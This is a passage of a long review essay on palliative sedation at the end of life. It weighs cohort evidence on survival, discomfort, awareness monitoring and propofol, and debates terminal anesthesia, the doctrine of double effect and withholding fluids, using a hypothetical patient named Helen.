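*Propofol for palliative sedation* (Almeida-Jardim and Reis-Pina, 2026) describes a Korean hospice unit where patients lived for a median of six days after starting intermittent sedation but only one day after starting continuous sedation. As with rising doses of morphine, this difference is weak evidence that continuous sedation shortens life, because doctors tend to choose it when death is already close.

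### Propensity-score weighting

The Japanese researchers adjusted for these differences with propensity-score weighting. A patient's propensity score is the probability that someone with her recorded characteristics, such as age, type of cancer, symptoms and blood test results, would receive sedation, as estimated by a statistical model. In the standard version of the method, a sedated patient with score *p* counts as 1/*p* patients, and an unsedated patient counts as 1/(1 − *p*). Patients whose treatment was unlikely given their characteristics therefore count the most.

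Suppose a hospice has 100 patients, and sedation has no effect on how long they live. Delirious patients are closer to death, and doctors sedate them more often:

| | Patients | Sedated | Propensity score | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delirious | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 5 days |
| Not delirious | 60 | 6 | 0.1 | 15 days |

The 26 sedated patients live for 7.3 days on average and the 74 others for 12.3, so sedation seems to shorten life by five days. Weighting counts each sedated delirious patient as two people and each of the six other sedated patients as ten. The sedated group then represents 40 delirious patients and 60 who are not, like the hospice as a whole. When the unsedated group is also weighted to match the hospice, average survival is 11 days in both groups and the false effect disappears.

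The example also shows two weaknesses of the method. Six people represent 60, so one unusual death among them would change the result substantially. Weighting balances only recorded factors, a limit it shares with the adjustments in the morphine studies.

### The two Japanese cohorts

Between September 2012 and April 2014, 58 palliative care institutions across Japan enrolled 2,426 adults with advanced cancer who were in hospital, in palliative care units or at home. The researchers left out 289 patients who lived for more than 180 days and 310 with missing data. Of the remaining 1,827, doctors gave continuous deep sedation to 269.

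Before weighting, median survival after enrollment was 27 days with sedation and 26 without. After weighting, the hazard ratio was 1.01 (95 percent confidence interval 0.87 to 1.17), so sedated patients had almost the same risk of dying at any given time as the others. The abstract also gives weighted medians of 22 and 26 days, but these do not match the one-day difference printed beside them, so the hazard ratio is the safer figure.

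If the risk of death stayed constant over time, a hazard ratio of 1.17 would shorten a median survival of 26 days by roughly four days. The study therefore makes a large average effect unlikely but cannot exclude a loss of a few days. The result did not clearly change with the volume of fluids patients received, but it did change with the setting of their care, so the average may not apply equally in a hospital, a hospice and a home.

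Measuring survival from enrollment is a bigger problem, because doctors usually begin deep sedation in the last few days of life, and these patients had enrolled long before then. If sedation shortened each of their lives by one day, the difference would have been hard to detect among survival times that varied by weeks. The model also used symptoms at enrollment, although the symptom that led to sedation may have appeared much later.

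The next Japanese study, EASED, was designed to address this problem. In *Continuous Deep Sedation is Not Associated with Shorter Survival*, Hisanaga, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2020) measured survival from the day a patient fell to 20 on the Palliative Performance Scale. The scale runs from 100 (full health) to 0 (death). A patient at 20 is confined to bed, depends on others for all care and takes little more than sips. Their model also included symptoms on that day. The study therefore compared people at a similar stage of dying, close to when doctors would consider sedation.

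Twenty-three palliative care units enrolled 1,926 patients with advanced cancer in 2017. After excluding those who went home alive, the researchers analyzed 1,625, of whom 156 received continuous deep sedation. Median survival from the starting point was 81 hours. The weighted hazard ratio was 1.06, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.33. By the same rough conversion, the result is consistent with a change in survival between a loss of about 20 hours and a gain of about 14.

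The doctors in EASED adjusted the dose to each patient's symptoms rather than simply aiming for the deepest possible sleep. *Lessons from the literature* (Pastrana, 2022) reproduces the published version's finding that only 66 percent of patients had reached −4 or lower on the sedation scale a day after sedation began. To check whether including the lightly sedated third might have hidden a harm to the rest, the researchers repeated the analysis with only the patients who had reached that depth, and got essentially the same answer.

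In exploratory comparisons in their 2020 preprint, Hisanaga and colleagues found a significantly higher risk of death with sedation among patients with primary lung cancer and among those with agitated delirium, but in no other subgroup. Chance could explain this, since testing ten independent subgroups in which sedation has no effect gives about a 40 percent probability of at least one false positive at the usual threshold. But a real effect is also plausible, because damaged lungs leave less reserve when a drug slows breathing. Helen would want to ask about this finding, and her doctor should mention it as an unconfirmed possibility.

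Pallimed's author predicted in 2009 that studies like these would never find a difference, even with more elaborate matching, because people who are about to die will do so soon with or without sedation. This is partly right, since the studies could easily miss a difference of a few hours, but the author also acknowledged that a massive overdose would be hard to miss. If deep sedation as Japanese specialists give it doubled the risk of death, the hazard ratio would be near 2, far above either interval.

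### Longer survival in Korea, no difference in China

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2021), in *Association between continuous deep sedation and survival time*, studied cancer patients in a Korean palliative care unit from 2012 to 2016, about a third of whom had received continuous deep sedation. They compared the 311 sedated patients with the 311 unsedated patients whose records made them seem most likely to receive it. The sedated patients lived 1.41 times as long, contrary to the fear that sedation shortens life.

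Park and colleagues counted survival from the start of sedation, which avoids an error that can favor sedation in studies that start counting earlier. Suppose a study counts from the day patients become bedbound. Two patients become bedbound on Monday, and their doctors plan to sedate both on Wednesday. One dies on Tuesday, so the researchers record her as unsedated. The other is sedated as planned and lives until Thursday. Sedation did not lengthen her life, but it appears to have done so because only patients who survived until Wednesday could receive it.

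However, an unsedated patient has no day on which sedation started, so the researchers had to estimate one. If their estimates tended to fall too late, the unsedated patients' survival would look too short. Doctors may also decide against sedating someone who is already slipping into a coma and has hours to live, which would leave more of the sickest patients in the unsedated group.

Sedation might prolong some lives, perhaps by sparing patients days of exhausting agitation. But an average gain of 41 percent is hard to reconcile with the Japanese results, and bias seems the likelier explanation for most of it. The Korean figures are still some evidence against a large harm, since the bias would have to be even larger than the harm to produce an apparent gain.

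Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous palliative sedation in terminally ill patients with cancer*, reviewed four years of practice in one Chinese hospital's palliative care ward. They used propensity scores to pair sedated patients with similar unsedated ones and found no difference in median survival. Median survival was also similar in an Austrian study, *Sedation at the end of life*, at 10 days with sedation and 9 without, according to Almeida-Jardim and Reis-Pina's review. The Austrian study covered 2,414 deaths in 23 palliative care units, but the sedated patients were younger (a median of 67 years against 74) and more often had cancer.

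### Longer sedation and care outside specialist units

Helen has about ten days to live and wants to sleep through all of them. Few patients in these studies were sedated for anywhere near that long. In Austria the median duration of sedation was 48 hours, and a third of the sedated patients were sedated for less than 24 hours. A typical EASED patient had little more than three days to live even before sedation began. The results will apply best to Helen in a week, when she can no longer leave her bed.

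If sedation lasts for weeks, the lack of fluids could cause death. Sedation this long is rare. Almeida-Jardim and Reis-Pina summarize a survey of 561 patients in Flanders whose doctors kept them deeply sedated until they died in 2007. Sedation lasted more than two weeks in 1 percent of general practitioners' cases and 4 percent of medical specialists' cases. No weighted comparison includes enough patients sedated this long to estimate its effect on survival.

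The same survey gives reason for caution in applying the Japanese results to every doctor who sedates. In 3 percent of cases the doctor had explicitly intended to shorten life. Specialists had sedated 28 percent of their patients without consent from the patient or the family, and general practitioners 5 percent.

When patients are sedated at home, outsiders often can't check what happened. Martín Utrilla, Oliver de Haro and colleagues (2026), in *Palliative Sedation at Home in Patients with Advanced Cancer*, reviewed 113 deaths under a specialized hospital-at-home team in Valencia. The team had sedated 80 of the patients, for a median of one day. For 24 of those 80, the staff had not recorded which symptom made sedation necessary, and they had not consistently used validated scales for depth of sedation or symptom relief. The patients may have had excellent care, but nobody could tell from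 such records whether the doses were proportionate.

An average can also hide a rare death. *Efficacy of Proportional Sedation and Deep Sedation Defined by Sedation Protocols* (Imai, Morita and colleagues, 2021) reported one fatal event related to treatment among 64 Japanese patients who received proportional sedation. If that patient lost two days of life and the others lost none, average survival in the group fell by 45 minutes. No cohort study could detect so small a difference, though the two days might have mattered a great deal to the patient. Researchers seldom look for such events. *How to measure the effects and potential adverse events of palliative sedation* (Belar, Arantzamendi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 26 studies and found a lack of measurement of possible adverse events.

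### How much discomfort falls

PalSed recruited patients with advanced cancer in hospices, palliative care units and hospital wards in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain between April 2021 and April 2023. Patients had to consent while they still could, before anyone knew whether they would need sedation. Of the 248 who joined, many moved to care elsewhere, 62 died without sedation, and doctors sedated 80. *Assessment of the efficacy of palliative sedation in advanced cancer patients* (Rijpstra, Vissers and colleagues, 2024) reports discomfort scores for 78 of the sedated patients.

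The staff used a scale that nurses had developed for people with advanced Alzheimer's disease, who also cannot describe what they feel. An observer watches the patient for five minutes and gives 0 to 3 points on each of nine items:

- noisy breathing and negative vocalization, such as moaning;
- a sad face, a frightened face and a frown;
- tense body language and fidgeting;
- a contented face and relaxed body language, which count in reverse.

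Total scores range from 0 to 27, and in earlier Dutch work, 8 to 10 counted as high discomfort. Doctors and nurses scored each patient shortly before sedation, again within six hours of its start, and then twice a day.

The average discomfort score was 9.4 before sedation and 3.8 within six hours of its start. Over the whole period of sedation, scores were 6.0 points lower than at the start (confidence interval 4.8 to 7.1). The typical patient went from high discomfort to fairly little, and most did so without any change to the initial dose. In a later paper on the same patients, *Symptom burden profiles and applied medication strategies*, Rijpstra, Kuip and colleagues (2026) report that staff needed a median of 30 minutes to reach what they considered adequate sedation in patients with one or two refractory symptoms, and 60 minutes in those with more.

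Deeper sedation went with less discomfort. The correlation between the two scales was 0.72, and each step down the sedation scale went with a fall of 1.6 points in discomfort. But many lightly sedated patients were comfortable too:

| Sedation score at the time | Observations | No discomfort (0) | Some (1 to 7) | High (8 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −3, drowsy to moderate | 144 | 41% | 42% | 17% |
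| −4 to −5, deep | 200 | 65% | 31% | 4% |

The table supports starting with light sedation, since two in five observations at those levels showed no discomfort. It also supports going deeper when light sedation fails. The patients in the two rows are not strictly comparable, because doctors probably left people lightly sedated when that was working.

Several features of the study will have made sedation look somewhat better than it was. The people who scored the patients were also caring for them and knew they had received a sedative. The same person filled in both scales, which may have strengthened the correlation. Rijpstra and colleagues noted that staff sometimes delayed a measurement until the patient's agitation had settled, and so probably missed some of the worst moments. The need for advance consent excluded many patients who deteriorated quickly or were already confused, and the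 project reached only 71 percent of its intended size. The study had no unsedated group, so it cannot show how much the scores would have fallen anyway, though severe breathlessness in a dying patient seldom goes away by itself within six hours.

Imai and colleagues compared the two kinds of sedation that Helen and her doctors are discussing. At 14 Japanese palliative care units, 64 patients received proportional sedation and 17 received a protocol intended to sedate them deeply from the start. The average symptom score, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.5 to 0.9 with proportional sedation and to 0.4 with deep sedation. After proportional sedation, 34 percent of patients could still communicate, compared with 10 percent after deep sedation.

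For Helen, half a point of extra relief would come with a much smaller chance of talking to her daughter. She might reasonably want that half point, particularly if it meant the difference between occasional choking and none. But the two groups were small, and doctors chose each patient's protocol. Proportional sedation also ended in deep sedation for 45 percent of patients.

A patient sedated in her last hours also loses less than it seems, because the disease often makes patients unconscious by itself. The Swedish study *Sedation in specialized palliative care* found that among patients whom doctors had not decided to sedate, only 20 percent were awake during their last 24 hours, and 15 percent were deeply unconscious. If Helen were sedated for ten days, she would lose the most in the first days, when she would otherwise still be talking.

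### Unresponsive patients who may be aware

The discomfort scale has a more basic limitation than observer bias, because it measures movement, sound and facial expression, which a sedative can suppress whether or not the patient still feels anything. If a doctor gave a fully conscious patient a muscle relaxant and put her on a ventilator, she would stop moaning, frowning and fidgeting, and her discomfort score would fall even though she was suffering as much as before. Unlike a muscle relaxant, midazolam acts on the brain and reduces awareness, but we can't tell from a low score alone how much.

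To answer a nurse, a patient has to hear her, understand the words, decide to respond and move. A drug or an illness can block any one of these steps. A patient who cannot open her eyes may still hear, and one who no longer understands speech may still feel pain or shortness of breath.

Observers sometimes mistake an unresponsive patient for an unaware one. *General anaesthesia in end‐of‐life care* describes critically ill patients and patients with severe head injuries who later recalled events from a time when doctors thought they were in a deep coma. Some patients diagnosed as vegetative produce appropriate brain responses to commands, and a few have answered yes-or-no questions through brain activity recorded in a scanner. These patients had injured brains and were not dying under midazolam, so their cases prove only that a person can be aware without visibly responding.

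Some researchers have therefore used the bispectral index, or BIS, to monitor dying patients. Electrodes on the forehead pick up the brain's electrical activity, and a computer turns it into a number from 0 (no detectable activity) to 100 (fully awake). During surgery, anesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60.

Almeida-Jardim and Reis-Pina report a Mexican study in which doctors monitored 20 cancer patients in this way while sedating them with midazolam and propofol. Four hours after the start, 31 percent of the patients were awake according to a bedside scale, but 56 percent had a BIS above 60. After 24 hours the figures were 22 and 33 percent. The two measures agreed only moderately, and at every check a few patients who looked asleep had readings in the waking range.

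A patient with a reading above 60 may not be awake. The manufacturer calibrated the index on people having anesthetics, not on people with failing organs, and both forehead muscle tension and ordinary sleep can produce high readings. A low reading is also inconclusive, because a dying brain may slow down for reasons unrelated to the drug. The monitor is more useful for showing when to re-examine a patient than for establishing whether she is awake. If Helen looked asleep but her index stayed at 80, a nurse would have a reason to examine her again and perhaps raise the dose.

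Doctors can wake patients from intermittent sedation and ask whether they felt any distress, but midazolam interferes with forming memories. If Helen slept for a night and remembered nothing in the morning, she might have felt nothing, or she might have felt short of breath at three o'clock and forgotten it.

*Comfort in palliative sedation (Compas)* (Six, Laureys and colleagues, 2018) describes a Belgian study designed to compare caregivers' judgments of comfort with measurements of brain activity and pain. Until such work gives a clear answer, Helen's doctors can tell her that sedated patients usually look comfortable within hours and that deep sedation makes awareness much less likely, but they can't honestly promise that she will feel nothing.

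### Propofol when midazolam fails

If Helen were still restless on midazolam and a second drug, her doctors could turn to propofol. It works within about 30 seconds and wears off within 5 to 10 minutes, so an experienced doctor can adjust its effect almost at once, but a patient may also wake quickly if the drip fails. Almeida-Jardim and Reis-Pina searched for studies published between 2005 and 2024 and found ten, none of them randomized. The studies covered 4,072 patients, but only 28 percent received any palliative sedation, and most of those received drugs other than propofol. In the Austrian study, for instance, doctors used propofol in 3 percent of sedated patients.

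Across the ten studies, 73 to 100 percent of patients had their symptoms under control. The most useful evidence concerns people for whom midazolam had already failed. In the Korean hospice unit, propofol relieved 12 of 16 such patients. In a Norwegian group of 14, including some for whom midazolam had also failed, all got adequate relief, although three woke unexpectedly and needed more of the drug.

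Slowed or weakened breathing was the main danger. It affected 5 of the 16 Korean patients on propofol (31 percent) and 11 percent of those on midazolam. None of them died of it. The drug may not explain the whole difference, because only patients for whom midazolam had failed received propofol, and they may have been sicker. A Spanish team started at a low dose, 20 to 30 mg an hour, and raised it every five minutes until the symptoms stopped. None of its 22 patients stopped breathing or died while the doctors were finding the dose.

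The survival figures are nearly impossible to interpret. Median or mean survival ranged from 19 hours to 38 days across studies, mostly because of differences in how ill the patients were and when researchers started counting. Nine of the 14 Norwegians died within 24 hours of starting propofol, but they might have died that day anyway, since doctors had reserved the drug for people whose suffering they could not otherwise control. Almeida-Jardim and Reis-Pina rate the certainty of the evidence as low for whether propofol reaches the intended depth of sedation, and very low for symptom relief, survival and breathing problems. They recommend it only as a rescue treatment for selected patients, given by experienced teams.

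A French team used propofol only briefly, to put ten patients to sleep while nurses carried out necessary care that otherwise caused them unbearable pain. On average, the doctors kept patients asleep for 13 minutes before stopping the drug, and the patients regained consciousness about 12 minutes later. Nine of the ten had their care without pain, though one patient stopped breathing for long enough that the staff had to interrupt the procedure.

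## Terminal anesthesia: aiming at unconsciousness until death

In palliative sedation, doctors reserve propofol for when midazolam has not worked. In *A conscious choice*, Takla, Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020) proposed using anesthetics much more widely. They argued that some dying patients should be able to choose to be fully unconscious from the start of sedation until they die, which they call terminal anesthesia.

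In one example, Mr. Holmes, 75, has bowel cancer that has spread to his liver and lungs. He probably has a week or two to live. He has slept badly for years, has no close family or friends, and dreads the pain and delirium he expects. He asks his doctors to put him deeply asleep and not let him wake again. They give him morphine and a low dose of propofol. He quickly loses consciousness and dies five days later.

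In proportional sedation, a doctor stops raising the dose once the patient looks comfortable. In terminal anesthesia, the doctor chooses a dose she expects to make the patient completely unconscious, whether or not a smaller one would bring relief. She goes no higher than that and tries not to weaken the patient's breathing or circulation. Terminal anesthesia has failed if the patient dozes comfortably but still wakes to her daughter's voice.

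### Who would qualify and how it would work

In *General anaesthesia in end‐of‐life care*, the same three authors and a fourth, J. J. Pandit, suggest limiting the practice to patients whom doctors expect to die within 14 days, because after that malnutrition could itself become a cause of death. The patient would have to consent in advance, knowing that she would probably never wake. If she could no longer decide, doctors could rely on her earlier statements or on someone who knew her wishes. Other treatments would not have to fail first. Someone who was not dying could not demand anesthesia, for much the same reason that doctors refuse morphine for a stubbed toe. If a patient were still alive after 14 days, the doctors could wake her and ask what she wanted next.

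The method goes back to John Moyle, an anesthetist and palliative care physician. In 1995 he described two patients who died peacefully after four and nine days on a propofol drip. Before surgery, an anesthetist typically injects 100 to 200 mg of propofol at once, which can stop a patient's breathing and kill her if nobody supports her airway. Moyle instead recommended a very slow drip, at doses as low as 5 mg an hour. Terminal anesthesia done this way would take effect more slowly than the story of Mr. Holmes suggests.

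Its main supposed medical advantage is greater certainty that the patient feels nothing. About 1 in 136,000 surgical patients is accidentally aware under general anesthesia without muscle relaxants. But according to the same article, Moyle's method produces anesthesia too light for surgery, so this figure may not apply to dying patients.

The evidence that terminal anesthesia does not hasten death is also thin. Proponents cite 22 Swedish patients who received propofol for up to 14 days, but according to Almeida-Jardim and Reis-Pina, doctors were aiming at conscious sedation in nine of them.

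### Unconsciousness as the means of relief

Morphine can ease Helen's breathing without making her drowsy. In a review that Takla and colleagues cite, only 23 percent of patients taking opioids at the end of life were drowsy. An anesthetic relieves her by making her unaware of the choking. If losing consciousness is a harm, her doctor intends that harm and uses it to bring about the relief. The doctrine of double effect forbids both intending a harm and using it as the means to a good effect.

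Evidence about survival cannot remove the difficulty, because propofol would relieve Helen by taking away her awareness even if it did not shorten her life. *Could palliative sedation be seen as unnamed euthanasia?*, a survey of French cancer staff, cites Morita and colleagues for the point that double effect does not justify sedating a patient who is about to die if reduced consciousness counts as the bad effect.

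Daniel Sulmasy, who defended double effect in the debate about morphine, argues that doctors may cause unconsciousness as a side effect but should almost never aim to keep a patient unconscious until death. *The last low whispers revisited* (Lee, 2026) sets out his argument in order to answer it. Sulmasy regards consciousness as a basic human good because people need it for everything that distinguishes a human life. He does not think doctors must always preserve it, but he thinks losing it is always bad. He accepts surgical anesthesia because it is temporary and serves to restore the patient. He allows doctors to aim at unconsciousness until death only when symptoms have taken over a patient's awareness so completely that she can no longer enjoy anything it normally makes possible.

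Sulmasy's objection also applies to proportional sedation, since a doctor who gives Helen even a little midazolam to dull her distress is aiming to lower her consciousness. The problem is easier to see in terminal anesthesia, where nobody can call the unconsciousness accidental. Defenders of sedation can answer that unconsciousness does not harm this patient, that the doctor does not intend it, or that double effect is the wrong test.

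### Whether unconsciousness harms a dying patient

Takla and colleagues think the value of consciousness depends largely on what it contains. They imagine a creature whose experiences are neither good nor bad, and suggest that it might lose nothing by becoming unconscious. A dying person's experiences can be much worse than that. In the studies they cite, between 59 and 88 percent of palliative care inpatients became delirious in their last weeks or hours. Once a patient is too confused to recognize anyone or follow a thought, she loses little or nothing more from deeper sedation.

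This argument does not apply to Mr. Holmes on his first day, when he is lucid enough to discuss his own anesthesia. For such patients, Takla and colleagues rely on the patient's own judgment. A healthy person may choose a general anesthetic to have a wisdom tooth removed, even if a local one would prevent the pain. Takla and colleagues see no reason to give a dying person less choice about whether to be conscious during something unpleasant.

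Lee argues more directly that unconsciousness can benefit a patient while it lasts. Suppose someone dies during an operation. Her family may wish she had never had the surgery, but they will not wish she had been awake for it. The anesthetic benefited her even though she never recovered, so its benefit cannot lie only in helping her recover.

Lee also describes Mara, a dying patient whose illness has made her unconscious. Her doctors could wake her, but she would then suffer unbearably until she died. She could still do something valuable while awake, such as facing the pain with courage, and she has left no instructions. If permanent unconsciousness were always worse for a patient than suffering, the doctors ought to wake Mara, but almost anyone would think that cruel.

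These cases are convincing against the view that unconsciousness until death is always a net harm. They support terminal anesthesia less strongly, because they compare unconsciousness with terrible suffering and not with lighter sedation. Lee's own principle permits a doctor to remove a function only when this is the least harmful way to benefit the patient overall, as when a surgeon amputates an infected leg. If proportional sedation would leave Helen asleep for most of the day but awake and comfortable for three hours, she would lose 30 good hours over ten days of terminal anesthesia. Terminal anesthesia would then not be the least harmful option, unless she puts no value on those hours.

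But gradual sedation also has drawbacks. Gilbertson, Savulescu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Expanded terminal sedation in end-of-life care* that a doctor who raises the dose only when symptoms return has to let them return first. Lightly sedated patients may also suffer without being able to show it. Helen would be weighing 30 hours with her daughter against an unknown amount of choking. No doctor can weigh these for her, which is the best reason to give her a say in how deeply she is sedated as well as whether she is sedated at all.

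Besides pleasant hours, she would lose opportunities that Sulmasy mentions, such as exploring what her life has meant, taking part in medical decisions, and teaching the people who will go on living. Mr. Holmes is a convenient example because he has nobody to talk to. Sigmund Freud, dying of throat cancer, refused sedation because he preferred to "think in torment".

Helen would also lose the ability to change her mind. If her estranged brother arrived on the fourth day, her doctors could wake her within minutes by stopping the propofol, but she would not know he had come and could not ask to be woken. She could leave instructions for events she foresees, or agree to a planned waking on the third day, though waking might bring back the suffering she wanted to escape.

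Some people think awareness is good in itself, whatever one is aware of, and would count every lost hour of it as a harm. Takla and colleagues reply that such people can refuse anesthesia but should not impose their view on others. That is a good reason not to force Mr. Holmes to stay awake, but it does not quite answer Sulmasy. He thinks consciousness is good for Mr. Holmes whether he wants it or not, and that a doctor who deliberately removes it harms him even at his request. To reject Sulmasy's view, one has to deny that something can be good for a dying man who has no further use for it. That denial seems right to me only in the sense that anyone who wants to keep him awake has to justify doing so.

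### Whether doctors intend the unconsciousness

Another defense is that the doctor intends only to relieve the symptom. Sulmasy himself uses a version of it for the kind of sedation he accepts. He argues that some sedatives relieve suffering directly by calming overexcited nerve cells, so any loss of consciousness is a side effect. Midazolam given for seizures is a plausible case, since it can stop them whether or not the patient falls asleep.

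In *Double-effect sedation* (2025), the Japanese ethicist Hitoshi Arima concluded that this defense is sometimes correct but very often false, because doctors frequently intend to reduce consciousness as well. As with Cox's potassium chloride, it matters how the drug brings relief. If it would ease the symptom even in a patient who stayed awake, her doctor can plausibly call the drowsiness a side effect. Mr. Holmes receives propofol to make him unaware of whatever happens to him, so this defense cannot justify terminal anesthesia.

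Doctors and nurses do not always describe their aims so clearly. Most of those interviewed in nursing homes and hospitals for *We don't want to sedate him* said they were not trying to reduce consciousness. Yet some wanted a patient to doze so that he would "no longer perceive the situation as bad". If dozing is what stops him from perceiving it that way, they are using reduced consciousness as a means, even if they would not call it sedation.

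Timothy Quill and several colleagues proposed that a doctor who gives a large dose at once intends unconsciousness, while one who raises the dose gradually merely foresees it. Arima (2020) argues in *Continuous deep sedation and the doctrine of double effect* that this distinction is mistaken. Suppose Helen's doctor starts midazolam on Monday, hoping that a little will be enough, and raises it on Tuesday. On Wednesday she is still choking. He raises the dose again, knowing that this will make her unconscious and that the choking will return if he lets her wake before she dies. By then he intends permanent unconsciousness, though he did not on Monday.

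Arima relies on Sulmasy's principle that someone who intends a result, and knows that something else must happen to bring it about, also intends that other thing. He admits that the principle needs a limit, because people took aspirin for headaches long before anyone knew how it worked, and they can hardly have intended each chemical step. He therefore applies it only where a person works consciously and directly on the intermediate step. A doctor who checks the depth of Helen's sleep and adjusts her drip to maintain it meets this condition.

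Arima allows for exceptions. If a patient has only hours to live and a small increase in her dose might put her to sleep, her doctor can honestly say that he did not intend to keep her unconscious until she died. Arima thinks such cases are rare but acknowledges that nobody has properly counted them. It can also be hard to tell when the intention changes. *Is this sedation?* describes a seamless transition from calming drugs to light or deep sedation, often with no clear point where intentional sedation begins.

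The doubtful part of Arima's argument is the word "permanent". Helen's doctor intends her to be unconscious only for as long as she chokes, and he would gladly wake her if her airway unexpectedly cleared. But if being unconscious for that long is a harm, he is using it as a means just as much as the doctor who anesthetized Mr. Holmes.

Starting with a low dose is still worthwhile because it preserves awareness in patients who never need deep sedation. In the study by Imai and colleagues, more than half of the patients on proportional sedation never needed deep sedation.

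### Whether double effect is the right test

In *Goods, causes and intentions*, Faris, Dewar and colleagues (2021) argue that the doctrine of double effect does not apply to palliative sedation. They searched the medical database PubMed and found 627 articles that mentioned the doctrine, 69 percent of them about end-of-life care. Doctors rarely cite the doctrine when they prescribe an antibiotic that might cause an allergic reaction, although the same reasoning would apply.

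They argue that the major moral theories do not treat sedation as a good effect outweighing a bad one. Aquinas did not include relief from pain among his basic goods, which were life, procreation, knowledge and sociability. Jeremy Bentham, who judged acts by pleasure and pain, would have approved of sedation without needing the doctrine of double effect. For a patient who welcomes death, even dying sooner may not be a bad effect. But someone who accepts the doctrine need not adopt Aquinas's list of goods unchanged. Pius XII, working in the same Catholic tradition, considered severe pain a sufficient reason to give a drug that might shorten life.

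Faris and colleagues also point out that doctors seldom know whether a drug or the disease caused a death. This is a fair objection to using the doctrine to excuse deaths that sedation may not have hastened. The objection is weak when the bad effect is unconsciousness, because propofol clearly causes that.

Their evidence on intentions comes from surveys in several countries:

- In a Dutch survey, 17 percent of physicians had sedated a patient with the explicit intention of hastening death, and another 47 percent had partly intended it.
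- Among Australian general surgeons, 36 percent had given more of a drug than symptoms required in order to hasten death.
- Among Japanese palliative care physicians, 38 percent had explicitly intended to keep a patient unconscious until death, and 11 percent had intended to shorten survival to some extent.

These answers are striking because doctors have legal reasons not to give them. But they do not show that the doctrine is irrelevant, since it still applies to a doctor who breaks it by sedating a patient in order to kill her. The Japanese figure is also lower than one would expect if most doctors who sedate deeply think of their intentions as Arima does.

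One could reject double effect and judge sedation by the patient's consent and benefit. This standard would permit terminal anesthesia for Mr. Holmes, provided he understood what he was giving up. Arima (2026), in *Considering the ethics of sedation, with an eye on euthanasia*, warns that it would also permit euthanasia in some cases, because a patient who wants never to wake may be equally willing to die and might benefit just as much.

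### Whether permanent unconsciousness is as bad as death

Arima believes that being unconscious until death is as bad for someone as being dead, because the patient could not tell the two apart. Suppose Helen could either die today or sleep without dreams for ten days and then die. Either way she loses the same 120 waking hours. If killing her would be wrong only because of the experiences she would lose, anesthetizing her until death would be equally wrong.

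Juth and colleagues were sympathetic to the idea that permanent unconsciousness is not bad for a patient who would otherwise suffer unbearably for the rest of her life. But they noted that the same reasoning could defend euthanasia, unless permanent unconsciousness and death differ in a morally relevant way.

Takla and colleagues think the two differ because doctors can reverse anesthesia. If Helen's doctors had misjudged her illness and she had months to live, they could stop the propofol and she would wake. This is an advantage over death, but only if someone notices the mistake, and it is small for a patient whose doctors are right about her prognosis and never wake her.

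They add that no legal system treats permanent loss of consciousness alone as death, and that patients in a permanent vegetative state count as living. That is true, but Arima claims only that sedated patients have lost as much as the dead have, not that they are dead. Lee raises the possibility that a deeply sedated patient may still be dimly aware of a comforting voice or touch. If so, her state could be better than death, but this would not help the case for terminal anesthesia, which is meant to remove such awareness.

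The best objection is that experience may not be all that matters. Pius's view that people do not own their lives implies that killing Helen would be wrong even if she had no conscious hours left to lose. Anyone who shares that view can consistently accept anesthesia until death and reject euthanasia, but someone who opposes euthanasia only because it ends a person's experiences would find it harder to defend that distinction. Arima, who wants to keep the ban on euthanasia, concludes that some of the sedation doctors now practice is unjustified. Lee leaves open the possibility that the case for sedation instead supports a defense of euthanasia.

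### How much people value awareness near death

Steinhauser, Christakis and colleagues (2000), in *Factors Considered Important at the End of Life*, surveyed 1,462 people in the United States in 1999. Among seriously ill patients, 92 percent agreed that being mentally aware was important at the end of life, compared with 65 percent of physicians. Nearly everyone in both groups wanted freedom from pain. The researchers also asked people to rank nine aspects of dying from 1 (most important) to 9. The average ranks were:

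| Group | Freedom from pain | Mental awareness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 3.07 | 4.58 | 1.51 |
| Bereaved relatives | 2.99 | 5.41 | 2.42 |
| Physicians | 2.36 | 6.12 | 3.76 |
| Other care providers | 2.83 | 5.91 | 3.08 |

All four groups put freedom from pain first, but the gap was much smaller for patients than for physicians. Steinhauser and colleagues suggested that physicians may be more willing than patients to give up lucidity for pain relief. If so, a doctor who chooses for a delirious patient what he would want for himself may sedate her too deeply.

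The patients came from veterans' hospitals, and 78 percent were men. All had been in hospital with a serious illness within the past year, but they were not necessarily close to death. A ranking also cannot show how much awareness someone would give up for a given amount of relief. Helen might rank freedom from pain first and gladly sleep through one bad night, yet refuse to sleep through her last ten days.

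In 2020, Takla, Savulescu and colleagues surveyed 509 members of the British public about terminal anesthesia itself, publishing the results in *British laypeople's attitudes towards gradual sedation, sedation to unconsciousness and euthanasia* (2021). Respondents were asked about a man in intense pain with about a week to live. Three quarters thought it ethical to offer him immediate and complete unconsciousness, and 88 percent wanted that option to be available for their own deaths. When asked what they would choose for themselves or a relative, 65 percent would choose it and 80 percent would choose gradual sedation. About half thought a dying patient should be able to have anesthesia on request even if doctors had not tried anything else.

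The survey also covered Arima's comparison. A third of respondents thought anesthesia until death was the same as giving a drug that ends the patient's life, and 54 percent thought it was not.

The wording probably made terminal anesthesia more attractive. The man in the story had no family or friends to be with him, so he would miss no conversations by being unconscious, and he would be free of pain at once. The respondents were 41 years old on average, and most were presumably not facing the decision. Views may change as death approaches. *Opinions about the new law on end-of-life issues*, based on interviews with French palliative care patients, suggests that such patients are probably more reluctant than the general public to legalize euthanasia.

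The American and British results are compatible, because a person can value a clear mind and still prefer unconsciousness to a week of severe pain. Neither survey measured how many waking hours patients with refractory symptoms would give up for relief, which is the decision Helen has to make.

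## Sedation without artificial fluids: when relief can cause death

If Helen chooses to be sedated until she dies, she and her doctors also have to decide about fluids, because an unconscious patient cannot drink. The Japanese cohorts suggest that carefully dosed sedatives do not shorten life much, but anyone who goes without water eventually dies.

How much this matters depends on how long the patient would otherwise live. Suppose Helen's ward has two other patients. Peter's organs are failing, and his doctors expect him to die in two days. Ruth has cancer in her spine and pain that nothing has relieved, but her heart and lungs are sound and she will probably live for six weeks. Their doctors put both patients under continuous deep sedation without artificial hydration.

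Peter will almost certainly die of organ failure before dehydration makes any difference. He had already stopped drinking, as people usually do near death. A drip might have harmed him, because a failing body cannot get rid of extra fluid, which collects in the tissues, belly and airways.

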